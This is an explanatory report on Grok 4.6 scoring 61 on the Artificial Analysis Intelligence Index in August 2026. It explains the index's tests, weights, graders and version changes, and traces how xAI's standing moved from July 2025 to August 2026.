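# Grok 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, August 2026

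## What was reported, and what a reader needs to know first

Grok 4.6 is a large language model, a program that writes text and code and can operate other software. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released it on 12 August 2026. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rates such models on a scale from 0 to 100. The San Francisco testing firm Artificial Analysis computes the index as a weighted average of several tests and publishes the results. Buyers consult it when choosing a model, and AI companies quote it when launching one. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* calls it "closely watched".

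Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the day of its release. Grok 4.5, released just over a month earlier, had 56. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had 61 at "max", the setting that lets it reason longest before it answers. Two Anthropic models scored higher, both at max: Claude Fable 5 with 62 and Claude Opus 5 with 63. Fable 5's score was "with fallback", meaning that a second model answered whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. Artificial Analysis wrote that the result put SpaceXAI "back" at the frontier, which loosely means the highest-scoring models; Artificial Analysis sets no threshold for it. Grok had last led the index in July 2025. SpaceXAI's announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), gives the same figures for four of the five models and omits Claude Opus 5, which scored highest.

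### Artificial Analysis

The firm began as a side project. In 2023 Micah Hill-Smith, now its chief executive, was building a research assistant for lawyers. Each step of the program needed a model that was good enough and cheap enough, but nobody independent was measuring both. AI companies published test results, but each prompted its model in its own way. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, Hill-Smith recalled that Google had written 32 worked examples per subject so that Gemini 1.0 Ultra would beat GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test. He and his co-founder, George Cameron, decided to run the tests themselves, the same way for every model. They put the results online in January 2024. The first rounds cost hundreds of dollars, which the two founders paid themselves.

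Artificial Analysis runs a website, still free, that compares more than 500 models, and more than 100 companies that host them, on test scores, speed and price. It makes money by selling reports and data to businesses and by running private tests for companies that build AI products. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription at $417 a month per seat, with custom prices and advice for larger organisations. The firm went through AI Grant, the start-up programme of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and raised a seed round. Standout, a job board, puts the total at $3.5 million. The firm's other backers include Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo and Clem Delangue, all well-known figures in the AI industry.

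This business model creates a potential conflict of interest, because the firm ranks companies that may also be its customers. Artificial Analysis offers laboratories "private benchmarking and launch support". Some of its investors also have ties to companies in the ranking. Standout's profile links Friedman to Meta, D'Angelo to OpenAI and Ng to Amazon. The firm's policy is that providers cannot pay for results, changes to the method or a place on the website, and Cameron told Latent Space that the public tests have no commercial model around them.

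That rule covers buying a score, but not the influence of shareholders or the milder incentive to keep a customer, and outsiders can't directly check either. The method is easier to check because Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, many of the prompts, the graders and a dated list of changes. A change that favoured one company would at least leave a trace. Several of the ties in Standout's profile are to SpaceXAI's competitors, and none are to SpaceXAI itself.

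Laboratories sometimes let Artificial Analysis test a model before the public can use it, through a private endpoint, which is an address where software sends requests and receives the model's answers. A laboratory could put a stronger model behind that endpoint than the one it later sells. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. It opens accounts that do not carry its own domain name and runs the tests again, so that the laboratory cannot tell who is sending the requests. According to Hill-Smith, no laboratory has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals cannot cheat.

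This is a good answer to the problem of swapped models if the firm does rerun the tests. The evidence is the founders' own word, given to Shawn Wang, an interviewer whom the firm lists among its backers.

Artificial Analysis did not state whether it had access to Grok 4.6 before 12 August. It published the score on the day of release, but this is only weak evidence of early access, because the firm aims to test every leading model within 24 hours of release.

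### SpaceXAI

The company behind Grok changed its owner and name within the six months before the release, so older Grok scores appear under the name xAI. Musk founded xAI in March 2023. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced that it had bought xAI, a deal that Fortune (2026) described as preparation for a stock market listing. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, and Gioino (2026) reported that its first day of trading "blew past expectations". SpaceX raised $75 billion, the most in any stock market debut, according to Bloomberg Government's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026).

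Four days later SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, for $60 billion in shares (Quartz, 2026). xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026) and released Grok 4.5 on 8 July.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, as Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reported from a regulatory filing. Cursor was therefore legally a separate company when both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out, although Axios' *Scoop*, on the launch of Grok 4.5, already described it as acquired. Cursor had announced a partnership with SpaceXAI in April to speed up the training of models, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that Cursor pointed to Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together.

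### From a single task to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the benchmarks behind the score of 61, has 89 tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, that a model must do by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Each task has automatic checks, and the model passes the task only if every check succeeds.

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so the score from a single run through the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 would depend a good deal on luck. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and reports pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over the three runs. A model that solves a task in two of its three runs gets two thirds of the credit for it. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4%, which works out to 236 successes in 267 attempts.

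Models read and write in tokens, and their makers bill by the token. A token is a word or part of a word. "Benchmark" might be one token or two, depending on the model. SpaceXAI charges $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million tokens of output. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token reply would cost 2 cents for the input and 1.2 cents for the output, or 3.2 cents in total. Output includes any reasoning the model writes before its final answer, and on hard problems the reasoning can be many times longer than the answer.

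The effort setting, with labels such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max, controls how long a model may reason. For example, a model asked for the number of weekdays between two dates may answer at once at low effort, while at max effort it counts through the calendar and then checks the count. More effort usually improves the score and costs more. One model can therefore have several scores on the index, and a score is incomplete without its setting. SpaceXAI's announcement compared Grok 4.6 at "high" with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 at "max". Each company decides how much reasoning "high" allows, so the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning for models from different companies.

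Much of the index consists of agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools. The clearest example is GDPval-AA, in which models produce the kinds of work that people in 44 occupations hand in, such as reports, slides and spreadsheets. A task might be to turn a folder of sales figures into a presentation for a board meeting. The model would have to open and interpret the files, run calculations, build the slides and submit them.

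A language model by itself can only produce text. To open a file, it has to write a command that another program, called the harness, runs before passing back the result. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, for GDPval-AA. The harness also sets limits, which can matter as much as the tools it provides. In June 2026 the firm raised the cap on GDPval-AA to 250 turns, where a turn is one round of command and result. A model that needs 150 turns to finish its slides would fail under a cap of 100 but could succeed under the new one without being any more capable. Comparisons between models are fair only if the harness is the same for all of them, or at least equally good for each.

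No automatic check can determine whether a presentation is good. Human graders could, but they are slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis uses model judges, which are language models that grade the work of other language models. Judging is simple for questions with short answers. If the reference answer is "Lake Geneva" and the model wrote "Lac Léman", the judge should treat the two as the same. Judging is harder for GDPval-AA, where the judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. A judge may favour work from its own maker's models, and the firm now uses a panel of three different models for this test instead of one.

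A pile of verdicts of the form "A beat B" is not yet a score. To get one, Artificial Analysis fits an Elo rating, a method that comes from chess. Each model receives a number, and the numbers are chosen so that the gap between any two models predicts how often one beats the other. For a model whose rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's,

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The formula gives a model an expected win rate of 50% against an equally rated model and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. On GDPval-AA, SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.6 at 1753 and Grok 4.5 at 1526, a gap of 227 points, so the judges should prefer the newer model's work about 79% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol stood at 1728, 25 points below Grok 4.6, so Grok 4.6's expected win rate against it is only 54%.

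Adding 300 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions, because the predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Someone therefore has to set the scale by giving one competitor a fixed rating. The version of GDPval-AA used to test Grok 4.6 fixed the rating of human experts' work at 1000.

### Why a score needs its version

Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests, partly because a test no longer separates the leading models once they all get nine questions in ten right. Another reason, Hill-Smith told Latent Space, is that laboratories work towards whatever the public measures. Models have become exceptionally good at competition mathematics, for example, but only part of that skill carries over to what most people use them for. Hill-Smith saw no remedy except to keep building new tests.

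Each version of the index is a specific set of tests, weights and graders, so a model's score can change a lot between versions even if the model stays the same. For example, if an index had two equally weighted tests and a model scored 90 on one and 32 on the other, its index score would be 61. If a new version replaced the easier test with a harder one on which the model scored 30, its index score would drop to 31.

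Something similar happened in January 2026, when version 4.0 of the index replaced version 3. VentureBeat reported at the time that the best models had scored 73 on the old scale and scored 50 or below on the new one. A chart combining the two scales would have shown a sharp drop in the middle of a year of rapid progress.

A new version of the index can keep the same tests and change only the grader, and a stricter grader lowers scores just as harder questions do. The score of 61 comes from version 4.1.1, which took effect in August 2026 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, replaced the model judges on three of the tests. Versions can also be short-lived. Version 2.1 lasted one day in August 2025, and version 4.1.1 was no longer in use by the end of September 2026. By December, the same Grok 4.6 scored 31 on a revised index.

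## July 2025 to July 2026: from first place to Grok 4.5

In July 2025, Grok 4 gave xAI its first lead on the Intelligence Index with a score of 73. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for second with 70. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported the ranking and Musk's prediction that Grok might discover "new physics" by the end of 2026.

### A lead on exam questions

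The index that Grok 4 led in July 2025 was very different from the one on which Grok 4.6 scored 61. It had seven tests, none of them agentic, so Grok 4's lead was in answering questions. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA Diamond has four-option questions in graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by specialists. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 consist of competition mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, and SciCode involves writing short pieces of scientific software.

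On 5 August, Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500 from the index, replaced the 2024 AIME paper with the 2025 one, and added IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. On 6 August it added AA-LCR, its own test, with questions about sets of documents about 100,000 tokens long. The leading models had been getting nearly everything right on MATH-500, so removing it lowered their averages. Grok 4's score fell from 73 to 68, although the model had not changed.

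OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day and took first place. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) gave the model 68 at high effort on the day of release. The ranking later listed it at 69, one point above Grok 4. That lead was about the same as the gap between GPT-5's scores at high and medium effort.

A margin that thin can depend on the choice of tests. AA-LCR, which tests how well models read long documents, joined the index the day before GPT-5 came out, and GPT-5 took the top two places on it, at high and medium effort. If eight tests count equally, an eight-point lead on one of them adds one point to a model's lead on the index. The timing is a little awkward because OpenAI had given Artificial Analysis early access to GPT-5. But there is no evidence that Artificial Analysis chose the test to favor GPT-5, and reading long documents is an ordinary ability to test.

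The next two revisions moved the index further from exam-style questions. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added two agentic tests, Terminal-Bench Hard (a forerunner of Terminal-Bench 2.1) and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, in which the model works as a phone company's support agent while another model plays the customer. In January 2026, version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the AIME. It added GDPval-AA; CritPt, a set of physics problems; and AA-Omniscience, which measures how much a model knows and how often it makes things up. Of the seven tests that had put Grok 4 first, only GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode remained.

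OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the new version with 51, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. VentureBeat had reported a score one point lower for GPT-5.2 at the launch. Grok 4 scored 42. In half a year it had gone from a three-point lead to nine points behind the leader. Rivals had released stronger models in that time, and the tests had moved from exam questions towards work with tools. Either change could have caused Grok 4's fall, and the total scores don't show how much each contributed.

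### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3

xAI brought out Grok 4.20 in March 2026. (The number reads as a decimal: Grok 4.3 came after it.) The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* gives its score as 48 with reasoning switched on, six points more than Grok 4. But the leaders had also gained six points since January. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 now stood at 57, so xAI was exactly as far behind as before.

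Grok 4.20 set a record on AA-Omniscience with a non-hallucination rate of 78%. The rate measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly refrains from giving a wrong answer, usually by responding that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis later measured a rate of 83% for an updated version, which it lists as Grok 4.20 0309 v2.

The record non-hallucination rate needs careful interpretation because a model can score highly by declining to answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 100% without answering any correctly. Grok 4.20 was not that extreme, but it declined a great many questions.

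Grok 4.3 followed on 30 April 2026 and scored 53, four points above the updated Grok 4.20. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) found the largest improvement on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, where its Elo rating rose from 1179 to 1500. By the Elo formula, judges should prefer Grok 4.3's work to its predecessor's about 86% of the time, and to that of GPT-5.5, which was rated 276 points higher, about 17% of the time. Grok 4.3 also reached 98% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom and kept its predecessor's 81% on IFBench, both among the leading scores.

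GPT-5.5 had come out a week earlier and scored 60. Its three-point lead broke a tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). xAI was now seven points behind the leader instead of nine.

Grok 4.3 ranked 17th in May, according to Liu (2026), in *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In a copy of the ranking from 7 June, in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), it was 12th, with a score of 53.2. The ranks may differ because a list can count a model once or once for each effort setting. By either ranking, xAI now trailed other companies as well as the large American laboratories. In the June copy, models from the Chinese companies Alibaba (which makes Qwen), MiniMax and Xiaomi also ranked above Grok 4.3.

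### How 53 became 38

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1 of the index, and Grok 4.3's score fell 15 points to 38. Most leading models lost points in the change, but few lost as many. GPT-5.5 went from 60 to 55, Claude Opus 4.8 from 61 to 56, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 57 to 46. Grok 4.3 also fell behind the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been almost two points below it on the old version but scored 44 on the new one, six points higher than Grok.

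Rescaling alone would not reorder the models, so the choice of tests must have mattered. Version 4.1 left out 𝜏²-Bench Telecom and IFBench, two of Grok 4.3's best tests, which probably explains part of the reordering. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench because it no longer distinguished the leading models, and replaced the telecom test with a harder one set in a bank. A model that got much of its 53 from those two tests would lose more points than one that was stronger on other tests.

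The change makes it misleading to compare the scores in the launch headlines. On like-for-like tests, Grok 4.5 gained 16 points and Grok 4.6 gained another 5. The headline scores were 53 for Grok 4.3 in April, 54 for Grok 4.5 in July and 61 for Grok 4.6 in August, which makes Grok 4.6 look like the larger improvement.

Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3, using a Grok 4.3 score of 38, not 53. Grok 4.5 initially gained 16 points over Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.6 later added 5. The other two points came from a regrading on 6 August that raised Grok 4.5 from 54 to 56 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

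### Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July 2026. Axios described it more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. Musk called it "Opus-class", a reference to Anthropic's Opus series, which had until recently been the company's best.

Grok 4.5's score on the index roughly supported Musk's claim. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 (60), Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). It scored higher than all of Google's models and all open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

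Its best results were on agentic tasks. In the new banking test, 𝜏³-Banking, the model again plays a customer-service agent. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of any model there, although that was only 33%, against 31% for GPT-5.5. On GDPval-AA its Elo rating was 1543 and that of Claude Opus 4.8 was 1600, which gives Grok 4.5 an expected win rate of about 42%. (SpaceXAI's table for Grok 4.6 has Grok 4.5 at 1526. Elo ratings drift as new models enter the comparisons.)

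SpaceXAI's own test results were more mixed. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reproduced three of them:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 78.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53% | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.2% | 58.6% | 80.4% |

All three concern software, but the Intelligence Index included only Terminal-Bench, the one on which Grok 4.5 nearly matched the best score. On DeepSWE, where models fix real problems that developers have reported, Grok 4.5 was 17 points behind Fable 5. An index with DeepSWE in place of Terminal-Bench would have been less favourable to Grok 4.5.

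Artificial Analysis runs DeepSWE in a separate ranking, the Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with a harness. Grok 4.5 scored 76 on that index in SpaceXAI's harness, Grok Build, on par with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Because the harnesses differ, these results do not compare the models alone.

#### What SpaceXAI changed

Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that Cursor called it "our most powerful model yet" and the first it had built for more than software engineering. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data from real developers.

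The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. A public code repository mostly contains finished programs and the changes that developers chose to save. According to Liu, the Cursor data also recorded how developers edited their code, which tools they called and how they worked with AI agents. A model that learns from such records is trained on the steps, including failed attempts and their corrections. Agentic tests require a model to work through similar steps, so the data plausibly helped on those tests in particular.

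But SpaceXAI changed other things at the same time. Musk disclosed that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), three times as many as its predecessor. The company also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model trained this way on hundreds of thousands of automatically scored tasks, most of them in software engineering. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the 16 points came from Cursor, the larger size or the extra reinforcement learning. Liu, too, warns against crediting the Cursor deal alone.

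#### More answers, right and wrong

On AA-Omniscience, Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly in July, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes something up when it lacks the answer, also rose, from 25% to 54%. In March, the company had set the record for the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis said larger models commonly know more and are also more confident in what they know.

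The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because its base shrinks as a model learns more. Grok 4.3 failed to answer 65 of every 100 questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to a quarter of those, or about 16. Grok 4.5 failed on only 48 and gave a wrong answer to 54% of them, or about 26. So the rate more than doubled while the number of wrong answers rose by about 60%. The same arithmetic for two other models gives the following, per 100 questions:

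| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (updated version) | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% | 69% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 68% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 61% |

The last column hardly changes between the three Grok models, which were each right about two times in three when they gave an answer. Grok 4.5 answered more often than its predecessors, so it also gave more wrong answers. That made it clearly more useful to someone who checks every answer, but riskier for someone who doesn't and would have been better off with "I don't know".

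Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score for this test, the AA-Omniscience Index, which subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. Grok 4.3 scored 18 and Grok 4.5 scored 26. GPT-5.5 would get about 20 by the same calculation, so Grok 4.5 scored higher on this measure than a model that ranked above it overall.

The changes in AA-Omniscience results had almost no net effect on the Intelligence Index. In version 4.1, accuracy on that test counted for 8% of the total and the non-hallucination rate for 4%. The 17-point rise in accuracy therefore added about 1.4 points, and the 29-point fall in the non-hallucination rate subtracted about 1.2. Almost all of the 16-point gain came from the other tests.

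### Eight days in July

Grok 4.5 soon lost fourth place. Within two days of its release, OpenAI and Meta both released new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, which scored 59, 55 and 51. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57 and entered the index in third place. Grok 4.5's score was still 54, but at least six models were now ahead of it.

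Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) pointed out that six laboratories now had a model above 50, up from two in early June:

| Laboratory | Best model | Score on 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Z AI | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |

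The count is correct on version 4.1 of the index, but it depends on the choice of 50 as the threshold. Two of the six laboratories cleared it by a single point, so a threshold of 52 would have left four. The growth from two to six is also a retrospective comparison, based on the newer, harder tests. According to MEO Advisors' copy of the ranking, at least eight laboratories, including xAI with Grok 4.3, already had a model above 50 on the scale in use at the start of June.

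The gap at the top narrowed regardless of the cutoff used. Claude Fable 5 led by four points in mid-June and by one point a month later. The top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other.

### Whether SpaceXAI "returned"

When Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, Artificial Analysis wrote that it brought SpaceXAI "back to the intelligence frontier alongside OpenAI, behind only Anthropic". Five weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had described Grok 4.5 as "bringing SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier behind only OpenAI and Anthropic". The word "back" implies that SpaceXAI had left the frontier in between, but whether it had depends on what "frontier" means, and Artificial Analysis used the word loosely.

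In August 2025, "frontier" meant the best result so far, and GPT-5 reached "a new intelligence frontier" by scoring higher than any earlier model. xAI was at the frontier in that sense for about four weeks in the summer of 2025. Grok 4.6 did not return xAI to that position, because two Anthropic models scored higher.

The announcement of Grok 4.5 used "frontier" for the ranking of laboratories, where SpaceXAI was third, but called the model's intelligence "near-frontier". The Decoder wrote "close to frontier performance", which seems a better description than "frontier" for a model six points from the top.

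By 17 July, "the frontier" had come to mean a fixed threshold of 51 points or more. SpaceXAI crossed that threshold with Grok 4.5 and stayed above it, so by this definition it could not return to the frontier because it had not left.

The August announcement set no line. It grouped Grok 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score, and called Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol models "within two points of it". Here the frontier is a small group just below the highest score. The distance between the best Grok and the leader shows when xAI had last been in such a group:

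| Date | Index version | Best Grok | Leader, or runner-up where Grok led | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.0 | Grok 4, 73 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 | 3 ahead |
| August 2025 | 2.2 | Grok 4, 68 | GPT-5, 69 | 1 behind |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | Grok 4, 42 | GPT-5.2, 51 | 9 behind |
| March 2026 | 4.0 | Grok 4.20, 48 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, 57 | 9 behind |
| April 2026 | 4.0 | Grok 4.3, 53 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 7 behind |
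| June 2026 | 4.1 | Grok 4.3, 38 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 22 behind |
| 8 July 2026 | 4.1 | Grok 4.5, 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 6 behind |
| 12 August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Grok 4.6, 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 2 behind |

The last column is only a rough guide across versions of the index, because most of the drop from 7 points behind to 22 behind came from the change of tests in June. But the general course is clear enough. xAI was at or next to the top in the summer of 2025, spent the following winter and spring well below it, and came within two points of it again with Grok 4.6. In that sense, it is fair to say xAI is "back" after about a year away.

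The firm's July and August sentences can both be true if "return" is read narrowly. SpaceXAI was the third-best laboratory on 8 July, lost that place to Moonshot AI eight days later, and passed Moonshot again in August to draw level with OpenAI. On this reading, the return involves only four weeks and one competitor, while most readers would take the word to mean more than that.

Axios called the August releases from SpaceX and Meta comebacks by companies "long stuck in AI's second tier", and Liu measured the rise from Grok 4.3's 17th place in May. Neither treated Grok 4.5 as the comeback, although on the same tests it had closed 16 of the 22 points by which Grok trailed the leader in June.

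## The version of the index in force in August 2026

Grok 4.3 scored 38, Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the same nine tests. Artificial Analysis introduced this set as version 4.1 of the index on 16 June 2026. It issued version 4.1.1 on 6 August, six days before Grok 4.6 came out. The update kept the tests and their weights but corrected one test and replaced the graders on three others.

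### Nine tests and ten weights

Artificial Analysis published the weights when it launched version 4.1. The table's last column shows how the grading worked after the August patch. The table also gives the number of attempts at each task where the firm's archive of retired tests lists that number.

| Measure | Category | Weight | Size | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Agents | 20% | 220 tasks, one attempt | Three model judges compare pairs of submissions |
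| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding | 16% | 89 tasks, three attempts | Automatic tests |
| 𝜏³-Banking | Agents | 14% | 97 tasks, five attempts | Check of a database, plus a model judge |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Scientific reasoning | 12% | 2,158 questions | Model judge with a reference answer |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | General | 8% | 6,000 questions | Model judge with a reference answer |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | General | 4% | The same 6,000 answers | The same verdicts |
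| SciCode | Coding | 8% | 288 programming steps | Automatic tests |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 6% | 198 questions | A program reads the chosen letter |
| AA-LCR | General | 6% | 100 questions | Model judge with a reference answer |
| CritPt | Scientific reasoning | 6% | 70 problems, five attempts | Automatic grading server |

The index has ten weights because AA-Omniscience counts twice, once for accuracy and once for its non-hallucination rate. If only accuracy counted, a model would score best by always guessing instead of refusing to answer. The non-hallucination rate discourages guessing more than its 4% weight suggests. With Grok 4.5's July results, replacing a refusal with a guess would raise the model's index score only if the guess had at least about a 70% chance of being right.

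GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and 𝜏³-Banking are all agentic, and together they make up half of the index. When version 4.0 came out in January, the four categories each counted for a quarter. In June, Artificial Analysis raised Agents to 34%, lowered General to 18%, and set Coding and Scientific Reasoning at 24% each. It called the new version "a shift toward agentic workloads".

The weights, such as 20% for office work and 6% for graduate-level science questions, are judgements about what matters that no measurement can settle. In September the firm added two tests and cut GDPval-AA to 10% and 𝜏³-Banking to 5%. Changes of this size can decide a close ranking. If one model scored ten points higher than another on Terminal-Bench and ten points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, moving five percentage points of weight from Terminal-Bench to the exam would lower its index score by one point relative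 to its rival's. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were that far apart in August.

A test's influence on the ranking can also differ from its official weight. A test on which the leading models all score close to the maximum hardly affects their order, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond in September. GDPval-AA had much more influence. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 at its launch by four points over Claude Opus 4.8, and GDPval-AA accounted for 1.8 of them.

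An average can also hide what each model is good at. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. GDPval-AA added about one point more to Opus's score than to GPT-5.5's, so the two models were roughly level on the other eight tests combined. A company that wanted help with reports and spreadsheets had a reason to prefer Opus, but the total score was of little use to a company with other needs. Artificial Analysis concedes that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". It publishes each test's result separately, so readers can apply different weights.

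### What a model has to do

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples. For reasoning models, it sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. If a request fails, the software retries it up to 30 times. A question that a developer's safeguards block every time may lower the model's score, though the firm considers the effect immaterial.

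The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Its harness, Terminus 2, shows the model the current state of the terminal and lets it plan its next commands. The model gets up to 250 of these rounds and at least two hours per task. The earlier test, Terminal-Bench Hard, allowed 100 rounds and a million tokens of input, so a model could reach a limit before finishing a long task. According to Artificial Analysis, the new limits mostly stop models that are stuck in a loop.

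In 𝜏³-Banking, the model works as a support agent for a financial company, and GPT-5.4 Mini plays the customer. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents, totaling roughly 195,000 tokens, by keyword, find the policy that applies, and make the right changes to the customer's account. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents. The test runs in its own harness, from the company Sierra. A conversation can have at most 200 steps, including the customer's messages.

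When the conversation ends, software checks the company's database. If the customer wanted to dispute a payment, for example, the database should show an open dispute. Without one, even a polite and fluent conversation gets no credit. GPT-5.4 Mini also judges some conditions that the test's designers wrote in ordinary language.

In SciCode, the model writes Python programs for scientific calculations. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which also lists the firm's other tests, describes 80 laboratory problems from 16 disciplines, divided into 288 steps. A model gets credit for each step it solves. The prompt includes background notes by scientists, so the test depends more on turning a method into working code than on knowing the method. In August the grader stopped any program that ran for more than 60 seconds, so correct code failed if it took longer. Artificial Analysis raised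 the limit to 300 seconds in September.

In the remaining five tests, the model answers questions without tools. GPQA Diamond is the simplest to grade, because a program only has to find the letter of the chosen answer. Experts with doctorates get 65% of its questions right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with access to the web.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis uses only the questions without images. The model writes an explanation, a final answer and an estimate of its confidence. A judge model, instructed not to solve the problem itself, compares the final answer with the reference answer. The exam's creators selected questions partly by testing candidates on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis therefore advises against comparing those models with newer ones, but this warning does not apply to the models ranked near Grok 4.6.

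CritPt consists of unpublished physics research problems. A model first works out its answer and then, in response to a second request, puts it into the required form, which may be a number, a formula or a Python function. The benchmark's official server checks the answer, running it on test cases if it is a function.

AA-Omniscience covers subjects such as business, law, health and software engineering. The judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

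The documents in AA-LCR include company reports, legal texts and government consultations, and most answers depend on several of them. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for 16 of the 100 questions, so the August scores relied on keys with errors or ambiguities. A model that lost credit on all 16 would have lost almost one point on the index. The actual loss was probably much smaller, and the faulty keys would have affected every model, though not necessarily equally.

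#### Public questions

Anyone can download most of these tests, many of them with answers. If the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer instead of working it out. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks, which may raise its test score more than it improves its other work.

In version 4.1, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt used material that Artificial Analysis counts as private. All but 600 of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions were secret, as were CritPt's solutions. Together the two tests made up 18% of the index. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the private share to 40%, saying this would make the tests harder for laboratories to game.

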